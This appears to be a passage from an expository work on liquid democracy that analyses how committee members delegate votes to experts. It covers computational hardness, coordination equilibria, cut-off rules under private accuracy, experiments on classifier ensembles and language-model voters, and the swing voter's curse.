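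### How hard it is to find the best pattern

In a small committee with several experts, somebody has to search for the best pattern of delegations. Caragiannis and Micha (2019), in *A Contribution to the Critique of Liquid Democracy*, studied this search for groups whose members can delegate only to people they follow in a network. A member's accuracy can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so some members may be wrong more often than right. In their model, a coordinator who knows the network and every member's accuracy chooses the delegations to maximise the group's accuracy.

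They proved that this problem is NP-hard. A method that solved every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the group's size would also solve a large family of famous problems, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Even getting within 1/16 (6.25 percentage points) of the best possible accuracy is NP-hard.

The proof translates a logic puzzle into a network. One member is always right but isolated, so nobody can delegate to her, and all the others are uninformed. The coordinator would ideally divide the others' votes equally between two people. If those two disagree, the always-right member's vote decides, so the group is wrong only when both are wrong, and it is right with probability 3/4. Any other delegation pattern gives at most 11/16. The network allows the equal division only if the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who could tell whether the group can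 reach 3/4 or at most 11/16 could also tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

The problem is difficult only because some members cannot delegate to certain others. If everybody could delegate to the member who is always right, the best delegation pattern would be obvious and the group would never err. *Tracking Truth by Weighting Proxies in Liquid Democracy* also relies on everybody being able to delegate to everybody for its result that divisible votes achieve full pooling.

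### Delegating to a less accurate member

Caragiannis and Micha also found that in the best delegation pattern, a member may delegate to somebody less accurate than themselves. In their example, Gita is always right, but nobody can delegate to her. Hugo has accuracy 0.5, Iris 0.7, Jonas 0.6 and Kim 0.5. Jonas can delegate to Hugo or Iris, and Kim only to Iris.

If all five vote, they are right 79.5% of the time. If Jonas and Kim both delegate to Iris, the most accurate person they can reach, she holds three of the five votes and accuracy falls to 70%. The best pattern is for Kim to delegate to Iris and Jonas to Hugo, although Hugo is only guessing. Iris and Hugo then hold two votes each and Gita holds one, so the group errs only if Iris and Hugo are both wrong, and its accuracy is 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 85%. Jonas's delegation helps because it prevents any one fallible person from deciding alone.

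The cause is again the network, which doesn't let Hugo delegate to Jonas. If it did, Jonas would cast the two votes with accuracy 0.6, and the group would be right 88% of the time. Where everyone can delegate to everyone, a more accurate member never needs to hold fewer votes than a less accurate one, because the two could swap the votes they hold without making the group less accurate. The swap changes the outcome only when they disagree and the other votes are close, and in those cases the more accurate member is more often right.

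Another of their theorems concerns members who know only the people near them in the network. In a committee of nine, for example, one member might have accuracy 0.7, while four have accuracy 0.6 and can delegate only to her, and four are isolated. If the isolated four are always wrong, the other five must all vote correctly for the group to succeed. The group then succeeds 9% of the time if all five vote themselves, but 70% of the time if the four followers delegate. If the isolated four are always right, the group needs only one more correct vote, so it succeeds 99% of the time if all five vote themselves and 70% of the time if the followers delegate.

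The followers cannot tell these situations apart, so no policy based on what they can see works well in both. Caragiannis and Micha prove that for every such policy, including delegating with some fixed probability, there is a network where it does far worse than having everyone vote or having all followers delegate, whichever is better there. The loss can approach 50 percentage points. This problem does not arise on a committee whose members all know one another's accuracies.

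### What the hardness means for a committee of ten

Caragiannis and Micha question whether voters acting separately can find the truth when even a coordinator finds it hard to arrange the delegations. Butterworth and Booth (2022), in *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy*, reply that liquid democracy does not need the best pattern of delegations, only a better one than the system it would replace. That seems right, and on the panel of nine with one expert, a single delegation achieves most of the possible gain. They also argue that a large electorate will almost surely be right anyway if its votes are spread over many people with accuracy above one half. This argument does not help a committee, which is too small to be almost surely right. Butterworth and Booth suggest that the problems apply more to small bodies, such as cabinet meetings, than to large electorates.

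Later proofs that the search is hard rely on features that the common-interest committee lacks, since its members all have accuracy of at least one half and can all delegate to one another. *When Can Liquid Democracy Unveil the Truth?* (Becker, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2021) proves an even stronger hardness result, but its construction needs poorly connected networks in which some voters are wrong more often than right. *Optimizing Viscous Democracy* (2024) extends the hardness result to rules under which a vote loses a fixed share of its weight each time somebody passes it on, and its proof also uses members who are always wrong.

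Hardness also describes how the amount of computation grows with the size of the group, so it implies little about small groups. The smallest network that the 2019 proof can produce has 3,201 members. Becker and colleagues computed exact optima for random networks of up to 13 voters. They also tried a simple search that adds or removes one direct voter at a time as long as the group's accuracy improves. The search came close to the optimum even though it was given each voter's accuracy only to within 0.05.

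Computing the accuracy of a group of n members under a given delegation pattern takes only about n² steps. Group accuracy depends only on how many votes each member finally holds, and ten votes can go to ten people in 92,378 ways. A computer can try all the divisions that the network allows. If everyone can delegate to everyone, more accurate members should hold at least as many votes as less accurate ones, which leaves 42 divisions to compare, or 138 if members may also abstain.

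## Getting the right number of members to delegate

On the original panel, where Carla is the only expert, group accuracy is 81.4% if two of the eight ordinary engineers delegate to her and the other six vote. All eight have the same accuracy and the same aim, so nothing about them shows which two should delegate. If they all reason alike, then either all of them delegate, and group accuracy is 80.0%, or none of them does, and it is 78.0%. To do better, identical engineers have to act differently without talking first.

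### The best plan is an equilibrium

Condorcet assumed that members vote according to their signals. In 1996 David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed that this is not always rational, even for a member who only wants the correct decision. In *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation* (1998), McLennan showed that the jury theorem still holds, because in a common-interest game any plan that makes the group as accurate as possible is an equilibrium.

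Members have a finite number of plans to choose from, so at least one plan gives the highest group accuracy. Under that plan, no member can do better by changing her choice alone. All members receive the same payoff, so a change that helped her would also raise group accuracy, which is already at its highest.

So if a group is accurate when all members vote according to their own signals, it has an equilibrium that is at least as accurate. Dhillon and colleagues apply the same argument to delegation. Under liquid democracy, members have every choice they have under direct voting and can also delegate, so the best equilibrium is at least as accurate as the best one under direct voting.

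The plan with two delegators is the best only among neutral plans, in which a member's decision to delegate does not depend on her signal, so it remains to check that no member could gain by making her decision depend on it. Dhillon and colleagues show that when everybody else is neutral, one of a member's best replies is neutral too. If any change could help her, some neutral change would help at least as much, and the plan would not be the best neutral one. So no member can gain by changing only her own behavior.

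The engineers still need a way to settle on one plan. Any two of the eight may delegate, so there are 28 equally good plans, and the panel benefits only if everybody follows the same one. If Ana and Ben follow the plan that names them, while Dora and Emil follow the plan that names the two of them, four engineers delegate and Carla decides alone. Also, although the theorem guarantees that a best plan is an equilibrium, other equilibria can be far from the best.

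### Equilibria that waste information

Suppose that all the other engineers, including Carla, delegate to Dora, whose accuracy is 0.6. The panel is then right 60% of the time, and nobody can improve on this alone. If Carla takes back her vote, Dora still holds eight of the nine. If Dora delegates to Carla, who has delegated to her, the votes form a cycle and count as abstentions, so a coin toss decides. Five engineers would have to take back their votes at once to be able to outvote Dora.

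Dhillon and colleagues point out that this kind of equilibrium exists however large the committee is, and that the delegate can be its least informed member. If a hundred colleagues delegated to Dora, she would still be right only 60% of the time, while the committee would be right about 98% of the time if everybody voted.

Game theorists often discard equilibria in which somebody uses a dominated strategy, meaning one that is never better than some other strategy and sometimes worse. According to Dhillon and colleagues, typical committees still have equilibria of the kind described above after these are discarded.

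A panel choosing Dora may seem far-fetched. Everybody choosing Carla is much easier to imagine, and is also an equilibrium. The table shows what one ordinary engineer on the panel of nine could do to raise group accuracy if the others either vote by their signals or delegate to Carla.

| Engineers delegating to Carla | Group accuracy | Best change by one engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.0% | Delegate |
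| 1 | 80.7% | Delegate |
| 2 | 81.4% | None |
| 3 | 80.7% | Take back a vote |
| 4 | 80.0% | Take back a vote |
| 5 to 8 | 80.0% | None |

With three or four delegations, a delegator who notices the mistake can correct it. With five or more, Carla keeps her majority whatever any single delegator does, so a panel that has delegated too much can stay that way indefinitely. At Carla's current accuracy, the panel loses only 1.4 percentage points. If her accuracy were 0.7, the panel's accuracy would remain at 70.0% when it could reach 75.9%.

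This sort of overdelegation also happens in practice. Dhillon and colleagues mention the German Pirate Party, where a few "celebrities" collected large numbers of votes.

In their own, subtler example, a committee has nine members, an expert with accuracy 0.7 and eight others with accuracy 0.6. Two members delegate to the expert, who then holds three votes. Three others each delegate to a different colleague, giving those colleagues two votes each. The expert loses only when the other three voters all oppose her, so group accuracy is 0.7 × (1 − 0.4³) + 0.3 × 0.6³ = 72.0%. The best plan, with a single delegation, gives 75.9%, and even universal voting gives 75.7%.

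No member can improve this committee's accuracy by acting alone, because its four voters already have the right weights for the four signals they use. The expert's signal is worth 2.09 ordinary ones, so the committee should follow it when at least one other voter's signal agrees and reject it when none does, and the current weights produce this result. A member can therefore help only by adding a fifth signal, but to do so she must take back her delegated vote, which upsets the weights. Accuracy falls to 71.7% if one of the expert's two delegators votes on her own signal, and to 71.9% if one of the other three delegators does.

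If two of those three take back their votes together, however, accuracy rises to 73.5%, and if all three do, it rises to 74.1%. One of the expert's delegators can then correct the original mistake, which was one delegation too many to the expert, by voting too. Once the expert holds three votes, ordinary members have reason to pair up, with one delegating to the other, to offset her weight, and each pair leaves another signal unused.

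### What independent choices cost

Suppose the engineers on Carla's panel know that two of them should delegate but have no way to agree on which two. Each could decide at random whether to delegate, using the same probability as everybody else. Group accuracy is then the average of the figures in the table, weighted by the probability of each number of delegations.

The best common probability of delegating is about 0.3, which gives a group accuracy of 80.6%. The chance that exactly two engineers delegate is only 30%. There is a 6% chance that nobody delegates and a 19% chance that four or more do. The average number of delegators is 2.4, a little above the ideal of two, because on this panel delegating too little lowers accuracy more than delegating too much.

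Without coordination, the panel therefore does about 0.8 points worse than under the best plan. It still keeps roughly three quarters of what delegation can add to universal voting, even though eight people decide at random whether to delegate.

The same method fails when the expert is only slightly better than the rest. If her accuracy is 0.7, one of her eight colleagues should delegate. But if each delegates with probability 1/8, so that one does on average, group accuracy is 75.1%, lower than if everybody voted. The best common probability is below 2%, and it improves on universal voting by only about 0.01 percentage points. A committee like this should either choose a specific member to delegate or not delegate at all.

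Random delegation at the best common probability is itself an equilibrium. This follows from a result about common-interest games in which some players are interchangeable and use the same strategy. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) shows that if these players can't improve the outcome by making a small change together, no single player can gain by making any change alone.

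They illustrate this with two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one that wants to go home and another that wants to go to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same group. If each taxi tosses a coin, the expected payoff is 1.5, and neither can raise it by changing its own choice while the other still tosses a coin. But if one taxi always takes passengers home and the other always takes passengers to work, the payoff is 2.

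Emmons and colleagues prove that in a broad class of games, equilibria that rely on randomising always have this weakness. On Carla's panel, when each member delegates with probability 0.3, Ana gains almost nothing by choosing always to vote or always to delegate. If Ana always delegates and Ben always votes, while the other six keep randomising, group accuracy rises from 80.6% to 80.7%.

### When everybody can safely delegate

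Coordination is easy when an engineer doesn't need to know what the others are doing. Dhillon and colleagues show that this holds if one member's log-odds weight exceeds the combined weight of all the others. On the panel of nine, the expert's signal would have to outweigh eight ordinary signals combined, which requires an accuracy above 0.962.

Their argument uses the iterated elimination of dominated strategies. One removes every dominated strategy, then removes any that are dominated in the smaller game that remains, and repeats this until no dominated strategies remain. If only one outcome is left, the game is dominance solvable, and players can predict the outcome without guessing which of several equilibria the others have in mind.

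Suppose that Carla's accuracy is 0.97, so the odds that her signal is right are about 32 to 1.

1. Carla considers her own vote. It matters only when she is pivotal, and the most that being pivotal could reveal is that all eight colleagues have signals opposing hers. That would divide her odds by 1.5⁸, or about 26, and she would still be more likely right than wrong. Following her signal is therefore at least as good as anything else she could do, and sometimes better, so all her other strategies go.
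2. Dora now knows that Carla will vote by her signal. If Dora delegates to Carla, then in every case where this changes the decision, it changes it to the option Carla's signal favours. That option is the likelier one, even if everybody else's signal points the other way. Voting, abstaining and delegating to someone else are all dominated for Dora, and by the same reasoning for the other seven.

After two rounds, everybody delegates to Carla. The bad equilibria have disappeared, including the one in which Dora decides. Identical members also act the same way, so nobody has to work out whether she is one of the chosen two.

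Without delegation, the other eight could leave the decision to Carla by abstaining, but whether abstaining is safe depends on what the others do. Suppose Emil always votes to reject and everybody else except Carla and Dora abstains. If Dora also abstains, the vote is tied whenever Carla sees a sound component and votes to approve. Dora could prevent this by always voting to approve, which would cancel Emil's vote, but that would be a mistake if Emil abstained. Delegating to Carla works in both cases. Dhillon and colleagues prove that when a committee has a perfectly informed member, voting without delegation is not dominance solvable.

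An accuracy of 0.962 is a demanding requirement, but coordination becomes fairly easy well below it. From 0.884 upwards, Carla should decide alone, so it does no harm if all eight colleagues delegate. Each of them also does best by delegating, as long as the others either vote by their signals or delegate to Carla too. The 0.962 threshold is needed only if the others behave in stranger ways. For an expert with accuracy 0.8, however, neither argument applies. Dora should delegate if fewer than two others have done so, and vote otherwise.

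### Lots, limits and turns

The simplest remedy is to draw two names by lot before the vote to decide who delegates. The panel then reaches 81.4%, and nobody has a reason to disobey, because group accuracy falls by about 0.7 points if one of the two votes after all or a third engineer delegates. A standing rota would work equally well. If the ordinary members are not quite equal, the committee should name the least accurate ones, since losing their signals reduces group accuracy the least.

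Someone has to decide how many names to draw, but a rough estimate of the expert's accuracy is enough. When the expert's colleagues have accuracy 0.6, drawing two names is best if the expert's accuracy is between about 0.771 and 0.835. If one name too many or too few is drawn, this panel is still right 80.7% of the time, slightly more often than if members chose independently whether to delegate, using the best probability.

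A voting platform could instead accept only the first ⌊w*⌋ − 1 delegations to the expert. Members then needn't know the number or follow any instruction. If all eight engineers try to delegate to Carla, the platform accepts two and tells the other six to vote. Those six need to vote themselves, because accuracy is 80.0% if their votes lapse and Carla decides alone, and 79.2% if they form three pairs and delegate within each pair. The limit doesn't help when too few members delegate, but that problem is less likely, given how much people delegate in experiments.

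Members could also delegate publicly, one after another. Ben Armstrong and Kate Larson analysed such a system in *On the Limited Applicability of Liquid Democracy* (2021). As Dhillon and colleagues describe it, every voter can see the delegations already made, and the process ends only when no further delegation would make the group more accurate. Armstrong and Larson proved that the process always reaches an equilibrium, where the group is at least as accurate as it would be without delegation.

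On Carla's panel, this procedure finds the best plan. Ana delegates first and raises the group's accuracy by 2.7 points. Ben delegates next and raises it by another 0.7. Dora sees that Carla already holds three votes, works out that a fourth would lower accuracy, and keeps her own. The order in which members come forward determines who delegates, so the panel doesn't need to draw lots.

With several experts, the process can stop too early because members delegate one at a time and each delegation must raise accuracy. In the committee of fifteen with two experts, for example, delegation stops once Carla and Felix have one delegation each, because a second delegation to only one of them would lower accuracy. Two delegations each would be best, but would improve accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. The procedure still guards against the serious failures because it never allows a delegation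 that lowers accuracy.

The guarantee depends on members judging each delegation by the cases where it would change the outcome. If Dora considers only that Carla is better informed than she is, she will delegate, and so will everyone after her. Drawing lots or setting a limit requires less of the members, because whoever sets the rule has already done the calculation.

### Tests on machine voters

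In 2021, Armstrong and Larson also tested delegation on classifiers, programs that learn from examples to sort new cases into categories. Engineers often combine many classifiers in an ensemble and let the majority decide, as in a committee. According to Dhillon and colleagues, the tests used the best possible delegations in small ensembles and quicker approximate methods in ensembles of realistic size, but neither improved accuracy significantly.

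This is roughly what the theory would predict if the classifiers were similar in accuracy. When no voter's signal is worth as much as two others' combined, delegation can improve little on universal voting. Consistent with this, Armstrong (2025), in *The Power of Experimental Approaches to Social Choice*, found in simulations with average accuracy held at 0.5 that delegation helped more as the voters' accuracies became more varied. Classifiers that learn from the same data also tend to make the same mistakes, so their votes aren't independent even before any delegation.

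Delegating in stages gave more mixed results. Armstrong and Larson (2024), in *Liquid Democracy for Low-Cost Ensemble Pruning*, started with 350 classifiers that differed only in their random starting points, and trained them on one batch of data at a time. After each batch, the least accurate classifiers delegated and dropped out, until ten remained. In the version they recommend, a classifier is more likely to receive a vote if it is much more accurate than the delegator, and less likely if it already holds many votes. The second condition prevents all the delegators from choosing the same delegate.

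When about 5% of the classifiers delegated after each batch, the final ten were more accurate than the full ensemble on three of eight data sets, equally accurate on one and less accurate on four. The differences ranged from a gain of 4.9 points to a loss of 2.6. *Liquid Ensemble Selection for Continual Learning* (2024) describes the method as typically more accurate than a full ensemble, which overstates these results. The method did reliably reduce the computation needed for training, since most of the classifiers dropped out along the way. When 85% delegated after each batch, and the batches were smaller, the method was less accurate than the full ensemble on seven of the eight data sets.

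In these tests a program chose all the delegations, so they show how well planned delegation works, but not whether voters deciding separately would arrive at the same plan. A more recent test comes closer to independent choice. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) had a small language model answer each of 12,032 multiple-choice questions 128 times. They divided the answers to each question into sixteen groups of eight, and each group acted as one voter supporting its most common answer. A group kept more of its vote when its eight answers agreed more, and passed the rest to groups with similar reasoning.

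With delegation, the groups answered 42.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 40.7% by simple majority. On the harder questions, delegation corrected a wrong majority 366 times and overturned a correct one 185 times. The whole gain came from how much of its vote each group kept. Directing the delegated part to better groups added nothing, and it lowered accuracy in 11 of the 25 versions that Sakai and colleagues tried.

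Unlike the engineers on the panel, these groups could split their votes. But they avoided the panel's coordination problem without drawing lots, setting a limit or taking turns in a set order. All sixteen followed the same rule, and they delegated different amounts because some had more reason than others to be confident in their answers.

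## When members know only their own accuracy

The eight ordinary engineers on Carla's panel found it hard to decide who should delegate because they were identical. Suppose instead that each ordinary engineer's accuracy is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7, and that each knows only her own. Carla's is still 0.8. The ordinary engineers are still right 60% of the time on average, so group accuracy under universal voting is still 78.0%. But all eight can now follow the same rule, delegating to Carla if their accuracy is below 0.55 and voting otherwise. On average two of them delegate, and group accuracy rises to 82.4%.

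When the engineers were identical, their best option was to have two of them delegate, which gave 81.4%. The new arrangement does better because the votes Carla receives come from the engineers with the least accurate signals. The engineers also don't need to draw lots or take turns, although they must still agree on the accuracy below which they delegate.

### Private accuracies and cut-offs

Mooers and colleagues analyse committees in which everybody knows who the experts are and that each expert has accuracy p. Each ordinary member's accuracy is a separate draw from a distribution that everybody knows, which covers the whole range from 0.5 to p. She learns her own accuracy and signal, then either votes or delegates to a randomly chosen expert.

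The analysis covers equilibria in which all ordinary members follow the same plan as each other, and all experts do too. A member's decision to delegate can depend on her accuracy but not on which option her signal favours. More elaborate plans that specify which members delegate might do better, but the members would have to coordinate.

The experts vote in every such equilibrium, but this is harder to prove than it seems, because chance may give one expert enough votes to overrule all the others. The other experts are more likely to all oppose her when her signal is wrong. Mooers and colleagues show that this never outweighs the fact that her signal is right more often than wrong.

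Each ordinary member should delegate if her accuracy is below a cut-off and vote if it is above. If Dora delegates, nobody uses her signal, so the probability that the committee decides correctly doesn't depend on her accuracy. If she votes, that probability rises with her accuracy, because there is always some chance that her vote decides the outcome. There is therefore at most one accuracy at which voting and delegating are equally good, and this is the cut-off. Every ordinary member votes if the cut-off is 0.5 and delegates if it is p.

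### The cut-off in a committee of three

*Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting* (Campbell, Casella and colleagues, 2022) works through the smallest case, with one expert and two ordinary members, Ana and Ben. The expert has accuracy 0.7. Ana's and Ben's accuracies are equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7.

As in the earlier committee of three, Ana's choice matters only if Ben votes and both their signals differ from the expert's. She should therefore assume that Ben has voted and that his signal matches hers.

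Call the cut-off t. If Ben votes, his accuracy is somewhere between t and 0.7, so on average it is m = (t + 0.7)/2. When Ana's accuracy is exactly t, she must be indifferent between voting and delegating, which means that

0.7 × (1 − t) × (1 − m) = 0.3 × t × m.

The left side is the probability that the expert is right and the other two are wrong, and the right side is the probability of the reverse. Replacing m with (t + 0.7)/2 and simplifying gives t² − 4.55t + 2.275 = 0. The only solution between 0.5 and 0.7 is t = 0.572, so Ana delegates with probability 0.072/0.2, or 36%.

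If Ana's accuracy is 0.6, she should vote, even though she knows the expert is more accurate. When her vote matters, Ben's signal supports hers, and Ben votes only if he is fairly accurate himself (0.636 on average). Together they are right in 53% of these cases. Campbell and colleagues call Ben's support an "implicit validation" of Ana's signal. If her accuracy were 0.55, she and Ben would be right in only 48% of these cases, so she should delegate.

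Both members vote with probability 0.641² = 0.410, and the majority is then right with probability 0.729. Otherwise the expert decides alone and is right with probability 0.7. Group accuracy is therefore 0.410 × 0.729 + 0.590 × 0.700 = 0.712. Universal voting gives 0.7 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.696, slightly less than the expert's own 0.700. The cut-off does better than universal voting or the expert alone because the members can overrule the expert only when both are reasonably well informed.

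The committee would do only very slightly better if all accuracies were public. It could then choose between majority voting and letting the expert decide for each pair of accuracies, and it would be right 71.3% of the time.

Ana's best cut-off depends on Ben's. If Ben always voted, his average accuracy would be only 0.6, and Ana should delegate whenever her own was below 0.609. But if Ben delegated below 0.609, the votes he cast would be more accurate on average, and Ana should delegate only below 0.552. Ana's best cut-off equals Ben's only when his is 0.572 or when both always delegate. Both cases are equilibria, and the second gives a 70.0% chance of a correct decision.

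### Why some delegation beats universal voting

Mooers and colleagues prove that this improvement extends from three members to committees of any finite size. With any number of experts and at least two ordinary members, some equilibrium with delegation is strictly more accurate than universal voting. Their 2022 version covered only odd numbers of members and experts, but the 2026 version removes this restriction. The proof has four steps.

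1. If the experts vote and the ordinary members share a cut-off, that one number describes the whole plan. Group accuracy changes continuously as the cut-off moves from 0.5 to p, so some cut-off gives the highest group accuracy.
2. This best cut-off is an equilibrium, by McLennan's theorem on common-interest games, which also covers plans that are best only among those in which similar members act alike.
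3. Universal voting is not an equilibrium. If everybody else votes, a member whose accuracy is barely above 0.5 can raise group accuracy by delegating.
4. The best cut-off therefore cannot be 0.5. It must involve some delegation, and it must be strictly more accurate than universal voting, since otherwise universal voting would itself be a best plan and so an equilibrium.

The third step involves the experts. Suppose the committee has an odd number of members, Dora's signal is nearly worthless, and everybody else votes. Dora's vote matters only if the others are evenly split. If she votes herself in that case, the committee's decision is little better than a coin toss.

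If she delegates, her vote goes to a randomly chosen expert, so it is more likely to end up on the side that has more of the experts. That side is also more likely to be right. The two sides have the same number of votes, and experts are more accurate on average than ordinary members. Dora's delegated vote is therefore right more than half the time. (When the experts are evenly divided too, delegating is as good as a coin toss, so she loses nothing.)

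A committee of nine might have one expert with an accuracy of 0.7 and eight ordinary members with an average accuracy of 0.6. If the eight members other than Dora are tied, the expert and three ordinary members face four ordinary members. Three ordinary members' signals on each side cancel, which leaves the expert against one ordinary member. The odds that the expert's side is right are (0.7/0.3)/(0.6/0.4) = 1.56, a probability of 61%. Delegating to the expert therefore gives Dora a 61% chance of being right in these cases, compared with about half if she votes herself.

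The calculation is longer for a committee with an even number of members, because a single vote can then only make or break a tie. The condition for delegating is still that ordinary members are less accurate on average than experts, which is always true in this model.

The requirement of at least two ordinary members rules out cases such as a committee of two experts and one ordinary member. The ordinary member's vote would matter only if the experts disagreed, and if she delegated it, it would then be equally likely to go to the right expert or the wrong one. She would do better to vote on her own signal, even if it were weak.

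Dhillon and colleagues' weaker result is that the best equilibrium with delegation is at least as accurate as the best one without it. They show that this also holds when members know only their own accuracy and some may secretly favour one option regardless of the evidence.

### Why the result needs nearly uninformed members

When all ordinary members have the same known accuracy, delegation doesn't help if the expert's worth, w*, is below 2. This result comes from the same comparison as a theorem that delegation can always help, although the two seem to contradict each other.

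Suppose again that the committee has one expert and an odd number of members, and that everybody except Dora votes. When Dora's choice matters, all the other signals cancel except one ordinary member's, which agrees with hers. She should delegate if the expert's log-odds weight is greater than her own weight plus that of a colleague of average accuracy. If all the ordinary members are equally accurate, the expert's weight must be more than twice an ordinary member's, so w* must exceed 2. If Dora's accuracy is close to 0.5, her own weight is close to zero, and the expert's weight only needs to exceed the colleague's.

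The theorem therefore depends on the assumption that accuracies can fall to 0.5. Suppose that the engineering firm tested its staff and appointed nobody with an accuracy below 0.61. Any two colleagues' signals would then be worth more together than the signal of an expert with accuracy 0.7, because two signals match the expert's when each has an accuracy of about 0.604. No pattern of delegation could then improve on universal voting.

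Mooers and colleagues defend their assumption as the better default and point out that the probability of a nearly uninformed member can be as small as one likes. The theorem still holds when that probability is tiny, but the gain from delegation may be too small to matter. In one of their examples, the expert's accuracy is still 0.7, but most ordinary members are close to that level, with an average of 0.65. The best equilibrium with delegation then improves on universal voting by less than 0.1%. The assumption suits a general electorate, in which some people know almost nothing about the question, better than it suits a panel selected for competence.

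### How much delegation to expect

The table shows the best cut-off for four committees. Experts have accuracy 0.7, and ordinary members' accuracies are equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7.

| Members | Experts | Best cut-off | Ordinary members who delegate | Universal voting | Best cut-off's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.572 | 36% | 69.6% | 71.2% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.543 | 21.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% |
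| 9 | 1 | 0.524 | 12% | 75.7% | 76.8% |
| 15 | 3 | 0.532 | 16.2% | 83.2% | 84.3% |

In the committee of fifteen, a member who knows that her signal is right 55% of the time should vote rather than delegate to an expert who is right 70% of the time. Campbell and colleagues call the low rate of delegation counter-intuitive.

The cut-off is lower in the committee of five than in the committee of three because other members may already have delegated. Suppose an ordinary member of the committee of five has an accuracy of exactly 0.543. If none of her three ordinary colleagues delegates, her choice matters when two of them agree with her and the third agrees with the expert. The expert is right in 54% of these cases, so delegating helps. If one colleague has delegated, the expert already holds two votes, and the member's choice matters only when she and her other two ordinary colleagues all oppose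 the expert. The expert is right in only 42% of these cases, so delegating does harm. She doesn't know whether a colleague has delegated, and at 0.543 the expected gain from delegating equals the expected loss.

With one expert, the average number of delegations rises only slightly as the committee grows, from 0.7 with three members to 0.9 with five and 1.0 with nine. This agrees with the rule for known accuracies, under which one member should delegate to an expert with accuracy 0.7 if the other members all have accuracy 0.6. Since a larger committee has use for about as many delegations as a smaller one, each member has to be less willing to delegate.

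In the committee of nine, delegation improves on universal voting by 1.1 percentage points. When all eight ordinary members had accuracy 0.6, it added only 0.2 points even with one of them named in advance as the delegator, and almost nothing without that coordination. Delegation is more valuable when members differ in accuracy, and members who privately know their own accuracy can use it to decide whether to delegate.

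### Why the gains stay small

Even so, the gains in the table all fall within the 1% to 3% range mentioned earlier. The committee of three shows why. Compared with universal voting, the best cut-off changes the decision only when both ordinary members would have voted against the expert and at least one of them delegates instead, which happens in 13% of decisions. The expert is right in 56% of these and wrong in 44%, so new mistakes cancel most of the corrections and the net gain is 1.6 percentage points.

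As with known accuracies, the gain fades in large committees. With a single expert, it shrinks steadily as members are added, while with three experts it grows at first and then shrinks. The best cut-off approaches 0.5 as the committee grows, so a very large committee using it behaves almost exactly like one in which everybody votes.

An expert who is far better informed than anybody else is again the exception. In an example from Mooers and colleagues, a committee of five has one expert with accuracy 0.9 and nobody else above 0.7. The committee gains about 14%, but it could get almost all of that by leaving the decision to the expert.

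### What a wrong cut-off costs

Members who all use the same cut-off may still choose the wrong cut-off. The next table shows group accuracy at different cut-offs when the committee has one expert with accuracy 0.7 and the other members' accuracies are again between 0.5 and 0.7.

| Cut-off | Ordinary members who delegate | 3 members | 5 members | 9 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | none | 69.6% | 71.7% | 75.7% |
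| 0.55 | 25% | 71.1% | 73.1% | 75.8% |
| 0.60 | 50% | 71.0% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| 0.65 | 75% | 70.4% | 70.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.70 | all | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

In the committee of three, every positive amount of delegation in the table is better than none. In the committee of five, the gain is almost gone when half of the ordinary members delegate. In the committee of nine, it is almost gone when a quarter of them do, and a cut-off of 0.60 lowers accuracy by 3.7 points.

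Delegating too little is much safer than delegating too much. A committee whose cut-off is too low gives up some of the possible gain, which is small, but still does at least as well as universal voting. Members who slightly overrate their own accuracy therefore do less damage than members who underrate it.

Mooers and colleagues find the same asymmetry in the committee of fifteen with three experts, where the largest possible loss is more than six times the largest possible gain. If all twelve ordinary members delegate, group accuracy falls from 83.2% to 76.7%. Assigning the votes at random contributes to this fall because it sometimes gives one expert enough votes to overrule the other two.

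Universal delegation is an equilibrium with a single expert but not with three, so the committee of fifteen cannot get stuck there. Suppose the other eleven ordinary members have delegated and Dora is deciding whether to do the same. Her vote matters only if the experts split two against one and the votes they hold are tied. In that case, the two who agree are right with probability 0.7. A delegated vote goes to one of those two experts two times in three, so it is right with probability 2/3 × 0.7 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.567. Dora should vote herself if her accuracy is higher than that, as it would be about two thirds of the time.

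A member can also go wrong if she reasons carefully about her own vote but forgets that her colleagues may delegate too. In any committee of odd size with one expert of accuracy 0.7 and colleagues whose accuracy averages 0.6, she should delegate if her own accuracy is below 0.609 and all the others are certain to vote. If every ordinary member of the committee of five reasons this way, more than half of them delegate on average, and group accuracy is 71.5%, slightly lower than if nobody had been allowed to delegate. In the committee of nine, the same reasoning lowers group accuracy to below 72%, compared with 75.7% if everyone had voted.

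## Delegation compared with abstention, divided votes and discussion

In the committee of nine with an expert of accuracy 0.7, group accuracy falls to 72.0% if every ordinary member with accuracy below 0.60 delegates. If the same members abstained, the committee would be right 76.7% of the time, about one percentage point more than under universal voting. Members who doubt their evidence could also cast a fraction of a vote, or compare evidence with others before voting. Delegation has to outperform these alternatives as well as universal voting.

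### The swing voter's curse

In the Illinois elections of 1994, about 3.1 million people voted for governor, but only 2.1 million voted on a constitutional amendment that came first on the ballot. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995), in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, ask why people already in the voting booth would leave a question blank. They answer that an uninformed person can do harm by voting.

In their main example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative that is better only if it is cheap. There is a 90% chance that it is expensive. At least one voter knows the cost, while the others know only the odds. The smallest case has one informed voter and two uninformed ones. If the uninformed voters both back the status quo, as seems natural given the odds, they outvote the informed voter whenever the alternative is cheap, so the group is right 90% of the time. If they both abstain,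 the group is always right.

Their mistake is to rely on the odds across all cases. An uninformed vote for the status quo changes the result only if somebody has voted for the alternative. The informed voter does so only when the alternative is cheap, so whenever the uninformed vote changes the result, it is wrong. Feddersen and Pesendorfer call this the swing voter's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the value of the prize.

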